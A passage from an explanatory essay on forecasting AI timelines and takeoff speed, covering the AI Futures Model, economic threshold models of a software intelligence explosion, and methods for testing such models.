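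The AI 2027 website called the scenario a best guess, and its timelines page showed three sets of results. Inputs from FutureSearch, an outside group, gave a median of 2032, while the AI 2027 forecasters' own inputs gave 2027 or 2028. That disagreement was a better guide to the uncertainty than any one of the distributions. But the page had no prominent warning that many of the inputs were judgements. Lifland later considered adding one but hesitated, partly because he feared some readers would then dismiss a forecast that he found informative.

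### The three stages of the new model

The AI Futures Model simulates timelines and takeoff together, in three stages. The first ends with an "automated coder", which can replace all of an AI company's programmers. The model extends METR's horizon trend as effective compute grows, and accounts for both slower growth in chips and staff and AI's help with research.

In the second stage, AI acquires "research taste", the ability to choose promising experiments and learn from the results. The stage ends when AI matches the best human researcher and can do all AI research. In the third stage, AI improves itself until it approaches the limits of intelligence. Some runs reach superintelligence within months, while others slow down until more compute becomes available.

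The AI Futures Project says that only some of the parameter values are based on data and that the rest are intuitive guesses. Some of the inputs it discusses have much more evidence behind them than others.

| Input | Main support |
|---|---|
| Past growth of the time horizon | METR's measurements |
| Whether later doublings get easier | Theoretical argument, and a recent acceleration with other possible causes |
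| Horizon needed for an automated coder | Judgement |
| How fast AI's research taste improves | How quickly AI passed through the human range on other measures |
| General ability implied by research ability | A conversion the modellers call very rough |

Kokotajlo asked whether an automated coder would need a horizon of one month of work or one of 100 years. The longer horizon is 1,200 times the shorter, or about ten more doublings, which would take more than three years at four months each.

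The new takeoff estimate depends on a calculation like the one for shrinking doublings. Suppose AI does all the research and only its research taste improves. Let b be how long each doubling of AI's effect on research speed takes, divided by how long the previous doubling took. In the AI 2027 takeoff model, b was about 0.7, so the first ten doublings together took only 3.2 times as long as the first alone. In the new model's median case, b is 1.2, so they take 26 times as long. Improving research taste alone then no longer produces an explosion, although growing compute can still speed up progress.

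The range around that median is wide. In 38% of runs b is below 1, so successive doublings get faster, and in 17% it is below 0.7. The estimate of b combines how much more the best researchers get from each experiment than typical researchers do, how quickly AI's research taste improves, and how quickly ideas get harder to find. Most of the change from the old model comes from the estimate of how quickly AI's taste improves. That estimate is based on the historical speed of AI progress on other skills, so it holds only if research taste improves in a similar way.

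Kokotajlo trusted the model less on takeoff than on timelines. He thought disputes about how to model takeoff mattered more than evidence about the parameters, and he expected little such evidence in the following year. If he is right, the percentages for b leave out the more important uncertainty, which is how to model takeoff.

### Why the dates moved

With Lifland's median settings, the old horizon model predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027 on the superexponential curve and in September 2028 on the exponential one. The new model predicts one in December 2031. The AI Futures Project breaks down the gap of about five years between January 2027 and December 2031 as follows.

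| Change | Approximate delay | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|
| New parameter values, mostly for the time horizon | 1 year | Partly new data: slower growth in 80% horizons accounts for 0.6 years |
| Less help from AI before the superhuman coder | 2 years | Corrected assumptions and a programming error |
| Slower growth in compute and staff | 1 year | Revised projections |
| Limited compute for experiments | 1 year | A factor the old model left out |

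New horizon measurements therefore explain 0.6 of the five years, or about an eighth. Even that figure may overstate how much the measurements count against the old model, because the comparison left out a strong 50% horizon result from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5.

The two-year correction had two main causes. First, the old model contained an unintended assumption that software progress does not get harder as it advances, so if AI doubled the speed of research, efficiency would grow twice as fast for ever. This amounts to setting β to zero in Jones's growth law. Second, the old model overstated AI's effect in the years before the superhuman coder. About half of that excess came from a programming error in the speed-up calculation, and the rest from an optimistic choice of formula.

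These faults were present in April 2025, and the parameter ranges did not account for them. Under the new model, the superhuman coder has only a 9% chance of arriving before the old model's median date. Nine days after publishing the new results, the modelers corrected their comparison of the two models, which moved the superhuman coder's predicted arrival slightly later and made the predicted takeoff slightly slower.

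Lifland now allows for such errors. He moved the new model's median from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to account for unknown mistakes and possible shortages of training data. He also moved the 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085.

The forecast still depends heavily on the shape of the horizon curve. When one user set every doubling to be equally hard, the model's predicted date for the automated coder slipped to 2042. Kokotajlo made the same change with his own settings and got 2034, five years later than before. With a doubling time of about four months, which is closer to the recent pace, he got 2030. He was not sure that he should have kept the other settings fixed, since someone who expects equal doublings may also need to rethink what horizon an automated coder requires. The eight-year gap between 2034 and 2042 comes from the other settings, so the effect of this assumption depends on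 them.

The data do not settle which curve is right. Around the start of 2026, AI 2027's critic thought METR's exponential trend had held up better than the superexponential one. METR's January 2026 figures fit steady growth only at the faster pace seen since 2023. Kokotajlo doubted that this faster growth was the start of a superexponential curve, because other benchmarks had sped up too, including ones that no one expected to follow such a curve. He thought the more likely cause was that companies had greatly expanded reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and he thought they could not keep expanding it at that rate. But he still found it plausible that the acceleration was an early sign of horizons growing without limit.

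Simpler methods gave similar dates. The AI Futures Project extrapolated AI companies' revenue, which was then about $20 billion a year and growing 4.1-fold annually, and found that it would reach $100 trillion around the end of 2031. It also reports that Davidson's Full Takeoff Model gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s when updated with recent data, and that GATE gives 2034. Their agreement is only limited reassurance, because they all assume that today's rapid growth in spending or computing continues for years, and a slowdown in investment would make them all wrong.

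### How an 18-month takeoff became a policy input

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project published a worked example for regulators. In it, AI takes 18 months to go from an automated coder to a system better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The economist Li Gan, of Texas A&M University, then used the 18-month figure in several papers on how to slow AI development.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, studies three companies racing to develop AI. The summary says that they get through takeoff in 18 months, and that a common rule on research would stretch it to 69. The 18 months is an input, though it looks like a result, and only the 69 months comes out of the model. Gan sets the speed of research so that takeoff takes 18 months when companies spend half their compute on capability research, then sets the strength of competition so that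 they choose to spend half.

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) asks how long two countries could sustain an agreement to pause. As chip stocks grow, a country that cheated could catch up faster, and in the main example the agreement stops being sustainable after 18.9 months. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) asks when a regulator can promise to limit both monthly risk and delay, and calls the 18 months a judgement, not an estimate. All three papers also take a 75% probability of catastrophe at full speed from the same worked example.

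Gan does vary the length of takeoff. Each paper repeats its main results with a 36-month takeoff, and the paper on racing also uses 9, 12 and 24 months. Doubling the length has very different effects on different results.

| Result | 18-month takeoff | 36-month takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Length of takeoff under a common rule | 69 months | 84 months |
| Last month in which countries can sustain a pause | 18.9 | 19.1 |
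| Risk of catastrophe with a 36-month joint pause | 2.3% | 10.3% |
| Risk of catastrophe with the best pause by one country | 29% | 49% |

The second row is stable partly because Gan assumes in both cases that the lagging country starts six months behind and would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that stopped. Those figures largely determine how long a pause can last, and they come from the same worked example as the 18 months. The test therefore shows that the length of takeoff matters little if the catch-up time is known. Monitoring costs matter much more. Halving them lets countries sustain the pause until month 31.8, while doubling them means countries cannot sustain it at all. In the risk-ceiling paper, all but one of the main comparisons keep their direction with a 36-month takeoff.

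Short takeoffs cause a different problem in the racing paper's model. If takeoff lasts less than about 13 months, no strength of competition makes companies spend exactly half their compute on research. If Gan keeps the original strength of competition and shortens takeoff to nine months, the companies spend 95% of their compute on research, the most the model allows, and finish in seven months.

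Gan reports that the AI Futures Model's published forecasts for this part of takeoff have medians of 9 to 18 months, so part of that range is too short for the main racing calibration. The 90th percentiles run from 3.6 to 15.5 years, so every forecast gives more than a 10% chance that this part of takeoff will last longer than the 36 months Gan calls a slow case.

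## Do smaller models that ask only whether progress accelerates give firmer answers?

Forecasters can use steady past growth to work out r, which determines whether a fully automated research loop accelerates, but not β, which determines how soon. In three 2026 papers, economists therefore estimated how strongly AI progress feeds back into itself, and compared the result with the threshold at which growth would keep speeding up, instead of forecasting a date. This takes far fewer inputs than a simulation of the world economy, and a reader can check most of the arithmetic with a calculator. But the estimates are so close to the threshold that an ordinary revision to one input can move them across it.

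### Several loops in one condition

The most general of the three conditions, from Davidson and colleagues, allows any number of sectors to speed up one another's research. Suppose a 1% improvement in either software or chips speeds up research in its own sector by 0.6% and in the other by 0.5%. Neither sector could accelerate alone, because 0.6 is below 1. But if both improve by 1%, research in each speeds up by 1.1%, so growth accelerates. That 1.1 is the dominant eigenvalue of the matrix of these elasticities. If the cross-effects were 0.3 instead of 0.5, the eigenvalue would be 0.9 and growth would slow.

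When the sectors differ and each one's own loop is below 1, progress accelerates if the product of the two cross-effects is larger than the product of the loops' shortfalls from 1. For example, a software loop of 0.8 and a chip loop of 0.2 have shortfalls of 0.2 and 0.8, whose product is 0.16. If both cross-effects are 0.5, their product is 0.25, so the pair accelerates even though the chip loop is very weak.

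Davidson and colleagues treat money as the same kind of connection, since higher output pays for more research in every sector. In their simulation, bottlenecks don't prevent the singularity if AI takes over more tasks fast enough.

In the simulation, that singularity arrives within six years, but the simulation assumes full automation of software research and does not predict when that will happen. The six-year figure is also less secure than the condition for a singularity, because it depends on how far the combined strength exceeds 1, not only on whether it does.

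### A threshold for each point of capability

Cunningham and colleagues wanted a condition that they could compare with AI research as it is now, when people still do much of the work. It follows from the growth law in a few steps. A 1% rise in algorithmic efficiency, A, changes the speed of progress directly by (1 − β)%. It also makes AI more capable, which adds some amount, m%, to research effort and so raises the speed of progress by a further λ × m%. Progress accelerates if the two effects together exceed 1%:

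(1 − β) + λ × m > 1, which simplifies to r × m > 1

If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, m is 1 and the condition is r > 1, as before. Today m is presumably smaller, and the researchers split it into two parts:

r × (research effort gained per point of capability) × (points of capability gained from efficiency) > 1

They measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7. The size of a point doesn't affect the condition, because if each point were half as large, efficiency would add twice as many points and each would be worth half as much research.

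In Cunningham and colleagues' rough calibration, efficiency and research effort both triple each year, so the first term, r, equals 1. They calculate the growth of research effort by averaging the growth of staff, experimental compute and the compute that runs AI researchers, weighted by each input's share of spending. These weights are right if companies buy the cheapest mix of inputs, because each input's share of the cost then equals its elasticity. Nobody outside the companies knows the shares, but staff and experimental compute grow at about the same rate, so any weighting of those two gives about the same average.

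The third term comes from Epoch AI's data on training compute and model scores. Scores rise by about 6.5 points for each unit of the natural logarithm of compute, or 4.5 points per doubling. The researchers assume that doubling efficiency raises a model's score as much as doubling compute, so they use 6.5 for efficiency too.

That leaves the middle term, for which they have almost no evidence. They therefore calculate how large it would have to be:

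1 / (1 × 6.5) = 0.154

Progress would sustain its own acceleration if one more ECI point raised research productivity by about 15%. At that level, a 1% gain in efficiency adds 0.065 points, which raises research productivity by about 1%. That is just enough to produce the next 1% gain as quickly as the last.

Cunningham and colleagues then make a rough estimate of the actual figure. They start from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when studies had not established that AI made programmers any faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more. Over roughly the same period, Anthropic's staff came to report a fourfold gain from using AI. Spread evenly over the 16 points, that is:

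ln(4) / 16 = 0.087

This is about 9% per point and below the threshold, so the researchers conclude that the loop does not yet sustain an acceleration.

Their conclusion is safer because the fourfold gain is probably too high and applies only to labour. If labour is a third of research spending, the gain is about 3% per point.

Another weakness is that the 9% may understate the recent rate, because it is an average over 16 points and AI's contribution has probably grown along the way. Suppose the first eight points raised productivity by only 10% in total, and the last eight accounted for the rest of the fourfold gain. The recent rate would then be 16% per point, just above the threshold. The researchers expect the rate to be rising, and cite a comparison in which Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64% of the time, up from 50% for Anthropic's models of 2025.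 The calculation also combines figures for different models, since the fourfold gain comes from a survey about Mythos Preview while the 16 points lead up to Opus 4.8.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest a second way to estimate the middle term, using the share of research spending that goes to running AI. They multiply that share by a number for how well more capable AI substitutes for a larger quantity of AI, which older studies put between 0.15 and 0.3. To reach the 15% threshold, companies would have to spend about half their research budgets on running AI if the number is 0.3, and slightly more than the whole budget if it is 0.15. The share is probably still small, so this method also suggests that the loop is too weak for now, but that heavy automation could bring it close to the threshold or past it.

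### One input can reverse the verdict

Published estimates of efficiency growth range from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year. If the true figure is tenfold and every other value stays the same, r rises to ln(10) / ln(3), or 2.1, and the threshold falls to 1 / (2.1 × 6.5), or about 7%. The estimate of 9% is then above the threshold, so the calculation implies that a self-sustaining acceleration has already begun. It implies the same for any growth rate above about sevenfold a year.

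Research effort may also be growing faster than the calibration assumes, since OpenAI reports that the compute it uses to run AI for internal coding has risen very rapidly. The next table adds a hypothetical case in which research effort grows fivefold a year.

| Efficiency growth per year | Research effort growth per year | r | Threshold per ECI point | Is 9% enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% | No |
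| 3-fold | 5-fold | 0.7 | 23% | No |
| 10-fold | 3-fold | 2.1 | 7% | Yes |
| 10-fold | 5-fold | 1.4 | 11% | No |

The third row may combine mismatched figures. The tenfold guess dates from 2026 and covers recent training methods, but the threefold growth in research effort mostly describes the years before AI did much of the coding.

Tenfold efficiency growth also fits badly with the slope of 6.5. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and efficiency threefold, that slope implies a gain of about 17 ECI points a year. With tenfold efficiency growth, it implies 25, yet the two Claude models in the calculation differ by only 16 points and came out more than a year apart. Reducing the slope to 4.4 would bring the tenfold case back to 17 points a year, but would raise its threshold to about 11%, so 9% would again be too little. The reversal therefore shows how easily the verdict changes, and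 is not good evidence that an acceleration has started.

The verdict also covers only the software loop. At 9% per point, the strength of that loop is 1 × 0.087 × 6.5, or 0.56, and the economic loops would add to this. Cunningham and colleagues leave them out of the calibration for simplicity and because they work more slowly, but they could still matter. Suppose each ECI point raised a company's revenue by 7%, and the company bought training compute in proportion to its revenue. This loop would add 0.07 × 6.5, or 0.46, and bring the total to just over 1. If a company's revenue tripled while its models gained 16 points, its revenue would have grown by about 7% per point. But revenue also rises for reasons unrelated to capability, and investors still fund most of AI companies' spending.

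Cheaper ways of running AI could also close part of the gap by letting a company run more AI researchers on the same chips. So far this seems to help little. In a METR experiment that Cunningham and colleagues describe, AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. They found cheap improvements at first, but had nearly stopped making progress after spending a few thousand dollars per run. People kept finding improvements, at roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed.

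### Two conditions instead of one

Tadepalli objects to treating AI progress as a single quantity. In the usual growth law, enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli finds it implausible that, as the law implies, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

His model divides research into many tasks, and any task that falls behind slows the whole. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do. Efficiency is how much work a given amount of compute produces on those tasks, so it rises when AI does them better or with less compute. Capability and efficiency both have to improve quickly enough, because each runs into a different limit.

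If AI stops becoming more capable, the tasks that only people can do limit research output. With Tadepalli's baseline value for σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, AI that can do half of all tasks can raise output at most 5.9-fold, however cheap it becomes. If it can do 90% of tasks, the limit is about 370-fold. Output is also limited if AI stops becoming more efficient, because there is then too little AI labour. If a company's chips can do only as much work as its human researchers, total output can at most double, even if AI can do nearly every task.

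Each limit gives a condition for a software intelligence explosion, and both returns must exceed 1:

efficiency returns = growth of efficiency / growth of research labour

capability returns = shrinkage of the human-only share of tasks / ((1 − σ) × growth of research labour)

Anthropic has rated how far AI has automated Anthropic's research tasks, but it has published only overall shares. Tadepalli therefore estimates the shrinkage by multiplying the growth rate of METR's time horizon, software's share of that growth, and k, which measures how quickly the remaining work decreases as tasks get longer. The full calculation uses six inputs. Growth is given below as a yearly multiple, and the returns are calculated from its natural logarithm.

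| Input | Baseline | Range | Main source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of efficiency | 2.5-fold | 1.5–7.5 | Four estimates, half the weight on falling prices for running AI |
| Growth of research labour | 2.4-fold | 1.9–3.2 | Staff at leading AI companies since late 2022 |
| Growth of the time horizon | 6.9-fold | 4.8–10.6 | METR's measurements since 2023 |
| Software's share of that growth | 0.46 | 0.31–0.71 | Comparison of software progress with compute growth |
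| Thinning of long tasks (k) | 1.31 | 0.52–1.87 | METR's timed tasks and a study of programmers |
| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | 0.61 | 0–0.83 | Mainly the value and range in GATE |

At the baseline, efficiency returns are 0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07, so each doubling of cumulative research makes AI 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the required doubling. Capability returns are 3.45, so each doubling of cumulative research raises the ceiling set by human work 11-fold, by cutting the human-only share of tasks by a factor of about 2.5.

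Tadepalli then drew all six inputs at random 200,000 times.

| Measure | Median | 95% interval | Draws above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 2.01 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| The lower of the two | 0.99 | 0.44–2.21 | 49% |

Both conditions held in 49% of the draws. Only the capability condition held in 37%, only the efficiency condition in 7%, and neither in the remaining 7%. Tadepalli chose the distributions to span the published evidence, and he says the 49% is not the probability of an explosion. He considers the data too noisy and too historical to support a precise probability, even if the model were right.

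He is more confident in the finding that efficiency is the more likely bottleneck, since its returns were the lower of the two in 80% of draws. This finding is more reliable because research labour growth appears in both returns, so an error in it raises or lowers both without changing which is lower. But the comparison still depends on k and σ, and all the evidence for k is indirect.

The 49% is compatible with the conclusion that the loop is currently too weak, because the two concern different periods. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI already adds enough to research to sustain an acceleration. Tadepalli's conditions concern the long run, after AI has improved enormously with the chips and human staff held fixed. Growth could slow for a time and still accelerate later, once AI had taken over enough of the work.

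### Which measurement would help most?

Tadepalli also calculated how much each input contributes to the uncertainty. He scored each draw as 1 if it led to an explosion and 0 if it did not. If a share p of draws lead to an explosion, the variance of this score is p × (1 − p). With p at 0.49, the variance is almost exactly the maximum of 0.25, because the two outcomes are almost equally likely.

Learning the true value of one input would usually move p away from one half and so reduce the variance. The first-order Sobol index, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol, is the share of the variance that this would remove on average while the other inputs stay uncertain:

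index = 1 − (average variance after learning the input) / (variance before)

Suppose a measurement is equally likely to raise the share of explosions from 50% to 80% or lower it to 20%. The variance would fall from 0.25 to 0.16 either way, so the index would be 36%.

The index is 45% for efficiency growth. None of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth led to an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth. The index is 11% for the growth of research labour and at most 2% for each other input. Learning all five inputs other than efficiency growth would together remove 24% of the uncertainty.

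The remaining 31% comes from interactions between efficiency growth and the other inputs, and these show up only when both are known. For example, if efficiency triples each year, the efficiency condition holds when research labour grows 1.9-fold but fails when it grows 3.2-fold.

This ranking is more useful than the 49%, because AI companies and their regulators can use it to decide which figure to measure first. But the ranking depends on the range given to each input, and Tadepalli's range for efficiency growth is narrower than the disagreement among his sources. He sets its width by averaging the sources' margins of error, using another source's margin for the one that reports none, and does not widen it to account for the differences between their estimates. The lowest of the four estimates counts only improvements that help equally at every scale, and it implies growth of about 9% a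 year. His distribution gives a value that low almost no probability, although he gives that source a sixth of the weight. If he had used that estimate in a sixth of his draws, none of those draws would have produced an explosion.

The result also depends on how Tadepalli weights his data. He gives half the weight to the prices of running AI because they come closest to the quantity his model uses, although they cover few AI models over a short period. With equal weights, average efficiency growth would be 0.79 instead of 0.92, and the baseline returns would be 0.92, below the threshold. He suggests that a regulator could prevent an explosion by capping efficiency progress. This would mean lowering efficiency returns by about 6% at his baseline and by 60% at the top of his 95% interval.

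An index also cannot rank anything the model leaves out. Tadepalli's model omits experimental compute, which may be the scarcest input in AI research, so no draw could show it to be important. He acknowledges this omission, and also that the model treats AI with better research judgement than any person only as more efficient at a task it can already do.

### Steady growth and fixed elasticities

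The threshold models have the advantage of being much easier to criticise than the large simulations. The 15% depends on three numbers and the 49% on six ranges, so a reader who doubts either result can see which inputs to dispute or change. The models are this simple because they assume that past growth was steady and that elasticities stay the same as AI improves.

The first assumption is what lets both papers calculate returns by dividing one growth rate by another. If efficiency growth is itself speeding up, the division gives the wrong answer, and correcting it requires β:

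r = (growth of efficiency / growth of research effort) + (yearly rise in efficiency's growth rate) / (β × growth of research effort)

Suppose efficiency and research effort both triple this year, but efficiency's growth rate is rising by 10% a year. If β is 0.5, r is 1.18 rather than the 1 that steady growth would imply, and Cunningham and colleagues' threshold drops from 15% to 13%. The threshold was supposed to make β unnecessary, but it does so only while growth is steady, and an accelerating feedback loop would make growth unsteady. Tadepalli's growth rates also come from different periods, since he measures growth in staff mainly since late 2022, but his main efficiency estimate covers only April 2024 to November 2025.

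The second assumption can fail even if every current elasticity is right. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of two processes that a model needs in training, only one of which AI can improve. Suppose each uses half of the compute. If AI makes the process it can improve ten times as efficient, total compute falls to 55% of its original level, so overall efficiency rises 1.8-fold. That process then uses only 9% of the remaining compute, and even infinite further progress on it could not raise overall efficiency above twice its starting level. Early measurements would therefore show a strong feedback loop shortly before it stalled.

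Fixed compute could stall the loop in a similar way if new algorithms still worked best in large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which automated researchers discover far better algorithms but gain nothing from them until the company has more chips. Ord's warning about extrapolating a measured elasticity also applies here.

Even if a model correctly finds that progress is accelerating, the acceleration may not extend to the whole economy. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help AI improve algorithms, from broad ones that are useful across the economy. The feedback loop needs only the narrow ones. Computers can quickly check whether a program runs faster, so AI might improve rapidly at such tasks while work that is harder to check advances slowly. The researchers consider a narrow acceleration more likely than a broad one in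 the near term. It could bring rapid advances in mathematics and software without a comparable acceleration in the rest of the economy.

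## How can a takeoff model be tested before its forecasts fall due?

Anyone can check a takeoff forecast once its date has passed, but by then the forecast is of little use. Modellers can find many of a model's faults much sooner, some without any new data.

System dynamics, the field that produced World3, has many tests for this purpose. *Levels of Confidence in System Dynamics Modeling* recounts that Jay Forrester and Peter Senge proposed 17 in 1980, which John Sterman reduced to 12 in 2000. *Appropriate Summary Statistics for Evaluating the Historical Fit of System Dynamics Models* (Sterman, 1983) argued that no single test can establish a model's validity. It makes sense to test the equations before comparing the model with the historical record, because a good match to history means little if the equations are wrong.

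### Extreme conditions

The easiest test is to set an input to an absurd value for which everyone knows roughly what should happen. Barlas showed in *Tests of Model Behavior That Can Detect Structural Flaws* that this can reveal mistakes in a model's structure. He simulated an imaginary epidemic, treated the simulation as the real world, and built models of it that contained deliberate mistakes. One model replaced births and deaths with a constant inflow of 23 people a month. Its output matched the "real" epidemic about as well as two runs of the original simulation with different random noise matched each other.

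Barlas then made recovery from the disease practically impossible. In the imaginary world, the number of visibly ill people rose sharply and then declined, because visibly ill people had no children. In the faulty model, the number rose sharply and kept growing, because the inflow of new people did not depend on how many were ill. Comparing the model with ordinary history would not have exposed this mistake.

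Jones's growth law fails a similar test. Ho and Whitfill point out that it implies enough researchers could produce unlimited software progress in five minutes. If λ is 0.5, for example, a trillion times as many researchers would work a million times as fast and make more than nine years' progress in that time. In reality, their first experiments would not have finished. A model that counts AI researchers without regard to their ability also implies that an infinite number of copies of GPT-2 would achieve a lot, which Ho and Whitfill doubt.

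After such a failure, a modeller can restrict the model to smaller changes or repair the equation. The economist Phil Trammell has proposed a repair in which the current quality of software limits how much extra research effort can achieve at any one time. Ho and Whitfill say this version is harder to estimate.

Passing the test is only mildly reassuring, because experts may disagree about which results are absurd. Barlas knew how his imaginary world would behave without recovery, but no one knows how AI research would behave with a billion automated researchers. Tank-Nielsen concludes in *Sensitivity Analysis in System Dynamics* that even thorough testing of this kind can increase confidence in a model but cannot prove it correct.

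### Recovering values that the modeller already knows

Next, the modeller checks her estimation method. She picks parameter values, uses them to simulate a record as short and noisy as the real one, and sees whether the method recovers those values. Brée and colleagues did this with artificial share prices to test their method for dating crashes.

For AI research, the method to test is a shortcut that estimates r by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Suppose the true r is 1.2, and research effort grew 1.5-fold a year for a long time, then began growing 2.5-fold a year. A modeller observes the next three years without measurement error. The table shows the estimates of r she gets from the shortcut.

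| β | λ | True r | Estimated r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 0.65 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.76 |
| 0.8 | 0.96 | 1.2 | 0.87 |

Every estimate falls below 1, so she would predict a slowdown in a world heading for an explosion. The shortcut fails because efficiency growth has not yet caught up with the faster growth in effort.

Cunningham and colleagues defend the shortcut by arguing that algorithmic progress has historically been smooth and steady. But efficiency growth in the first row of the table rises only from 1.6-fold to 2-fold a year over the three years, and the available measurements could easily miss a rise that small. The r of 0.96 based on OpenAI's growth since late 2022 may therefore be too low.

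Recovering the right values shows that a method works if the equations are correct, but it doesn't test the equations themselves, because the modeller used the same equations to create the data.

### Fixing one parameter and refitting the rest

Even if a method works well in general, the data may not determine a particular parameter. Raue and colleagues (2009) developed a test for this using profile likelihood in *Structural and Practical Identifiability Analysis of Partially Observed Dynamical Models*. The modeller fixes one parameter, adjusts the others to fit the data as closely as possible, and records the quality of the fit. She then changes the fixed parameter slightly and repeats.

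If the data determine the parameter, the fit gets clearly worse as the modeller moves the parameter away from its best value in either direction. If the fit stays equally good however far the modeller moves it, more data of the same kind will not help determine it. If the fit gets worse too slowly to rule out distant values, the data are informative but too few or too noisy.

With steady growth, β fails this test completely. A break in the trend helps, but perhaps not enough. In the earlier example with r at 1.2, research effort stopped growing for a year. If efficiency rose 2.4-fold in that year and the error in measuring the rise was 10%, the 95% interval for β would run from about 0.05 to 1.3.

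If AI then took over all the research with efficiency still tripling yearly and compute fixed, the singularity would come after about a century at one end of that interval and three and a half years at the other. Ord requires λ to be no more than 1, which rules out a singularity in less than five and a half years but doesn't rule out the later dates.

A narrow interval would show that the data determine the parameter within this set of equations. Under different equations, the parameter might take another value or have no meaning.

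### Changing the inputs together

Once the modeller knows how uncertain each input is, she can test how much that uncertainty affects the forecast. Changing one input at a time can hide interactions, as Davidson's reviewer warned. Suppose λ is 0.45 and β is 0.51, so r is 0.88 and progress slows down. Raising λ by 10% increases r to 0.97, and lowering β by 10% increases it to 0.98. Neither change alone produces an explosion, but making both increases r to 1.08, which does.

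Saltelli and Annoni (2010), in *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis*, used geometry to show how much a modeller misses by changing one input at a time. If two inputs are the sides of a square and the best guess is its centre, these tests all lie on a cross, and the circle that contains the cross fills 79% of the square. With three inputs, the corresponding ball fills 52% of a cube. With ten inputs the share is 0.25%, so nearly all possible combinations lie outside the region that contains the tests.

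Modellers should sample all the inputs at once and use a measure such as the Sobol index to find which ones most affect the forecast. They also have to decide which inputs, such as λ and β, should vary together.

A test of this kind may show that the model needs more detail. But Puy and colleagues (2022) found, in *Models with Higher Effective Dimensions Tend to Produce More Uncertain Estimates*, that adding detail tends to widen the range of a model's results, because each new part brings uncertain parameters and new interactions. The product of four independent inputs, each uncertain by a factor of two, is uncertain by a factor of four. With nine such inputs, the factor is eight. Adding experimental compute to Tadepalli's model would make it more realistic and probably less precise. The simple model's range is narrower partly because it leaves out the uncertainty about experimental compute.

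A result that stays the same under all these changes is robust to errors in the inputs, provided the modeller chose wide enough ranges. Tank-Nielsen notes that models of this type are usually more sensitive to their structure than to their parameters, so the next step is to change the equations.

### Running other equations on the same data

Ho and Whitfill also asked what happens to their estimates of r if AI labour grows while the compute for experiments stays fixed. If the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is 1, only labour's share of research spending counts:

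effective r = r × (1 − compute's share of research spending)

They put compute's share at about two-thirds, which cuts every estimate to a third of its original value.

| Field | r with the usual law | r with fixed experimental compute |
|---|---|---|
| Computer vision, central estimate | 1.26 | 0.42 |
| Language models, central estimate | 1.89 | 0.63 |
| Language models, top of the range | 3.21 | 1.07 |

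These two equations give very different forecasts. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses the usual law to calculate that AI progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation, if r stayed near Ho and Whitfill's central estimates and nothing else slowed progress. With fixed experimental compute, the same estimates imply that progress would slow down.

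Compute's share of spending is also uncertain. Ho and Whitfill estimated it at 59% to 75% from OpenAI's 2024 budget. The central estimate for language models would stay above 1 only if the share were below 47%. But the whole reduction disappears if better algorithms let the same chips run proportionally more useful experiments.

Past data also might not distinguish the usual equation for an AI system's capability from one that describes Cunningham and colleagues' extreme case, in which better algorithms are no use without more chips. The usual equation is A × T, where T is the system's training compute. The other is the smaller of A and T, multiplied by T. The two give identical results as long as A is below T. If a company then stops adding compute, capability keeps rising with A under the first equation but cannot exceed T² under the second.

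If changing the equation reverses a forecast, the modeller should report both results. Whitfill and Wu did this with their two versions of research compute, and concluded that the feasibility of a software intelligence explosion is highly sensitive to which one is right. If every equation tried gives the same forecast, the forecast is safer, but an equation no one has thought of might still give a different one.

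### How much can a hindcast detect?

Before running a hindcast, in which the model predicts past years it was not fitted to, the modeller should work out whether the test could detect the difference she cares about.

We can fit an ordinary exponential to the values in years 0 to 3 of the earlier path, which has p at 1.1 and becomes infinite in year 10.

| Year | Accelerating path | Fitted exponential | Difference |
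|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.93 | +7% |
| 1 | 2.87 | 3.06 | −6% |
| 2 | 9.31 | 10.0 | −7% |
| 3 | 35.4 | 32.9 | +7% |
| 4 | 165 | 108 | +53% |
| 5 | 1,024 | 354 | 2.9 times |
| 10 | infinite | about 134,500 | |

The two curves are never more than 8% apart during the first four readings, so telling them apart requires precise measurements. If each reading has a random error of 5%, a standard statistical test would detect the acceleration about 80% of the time. The detection rate falls to 29% with errors of 10% and to 11% with errors of 20%, which is not much higher than the test's 5% false alarm rate.

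Current estimates of algorithmic efficiency disagree by much more than 20%. Some of this disagreement may be a constant bias in the growth rate, which would not hide a change of pace. But switching to new benchmarks or starting to count post-training can create an apparent change of pace or hide a real one.

A few more years of data would help distinguish growth towards a singularity from exponential growth. Even with errors of 10%, the reading for year 4 would be about 2.7 standard deviations above the exponential's prediction, and the reading for year 5 would be more than five standard deviations above it. But by year 5, half the time before the singularity would have passed.

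A model can pass a hindcast for the wrong reason. If a company hired faster in years 4 and 5, efficiency could have accelerated without any help from AI. Modellers also usually know what happened in the years they hold back, and may have chosen their equations accordingly. Someone who builds a model in 2026 that matches the 2025 data has not shown that she could have predicted them in 2024.

### Can the model beat a straight line?

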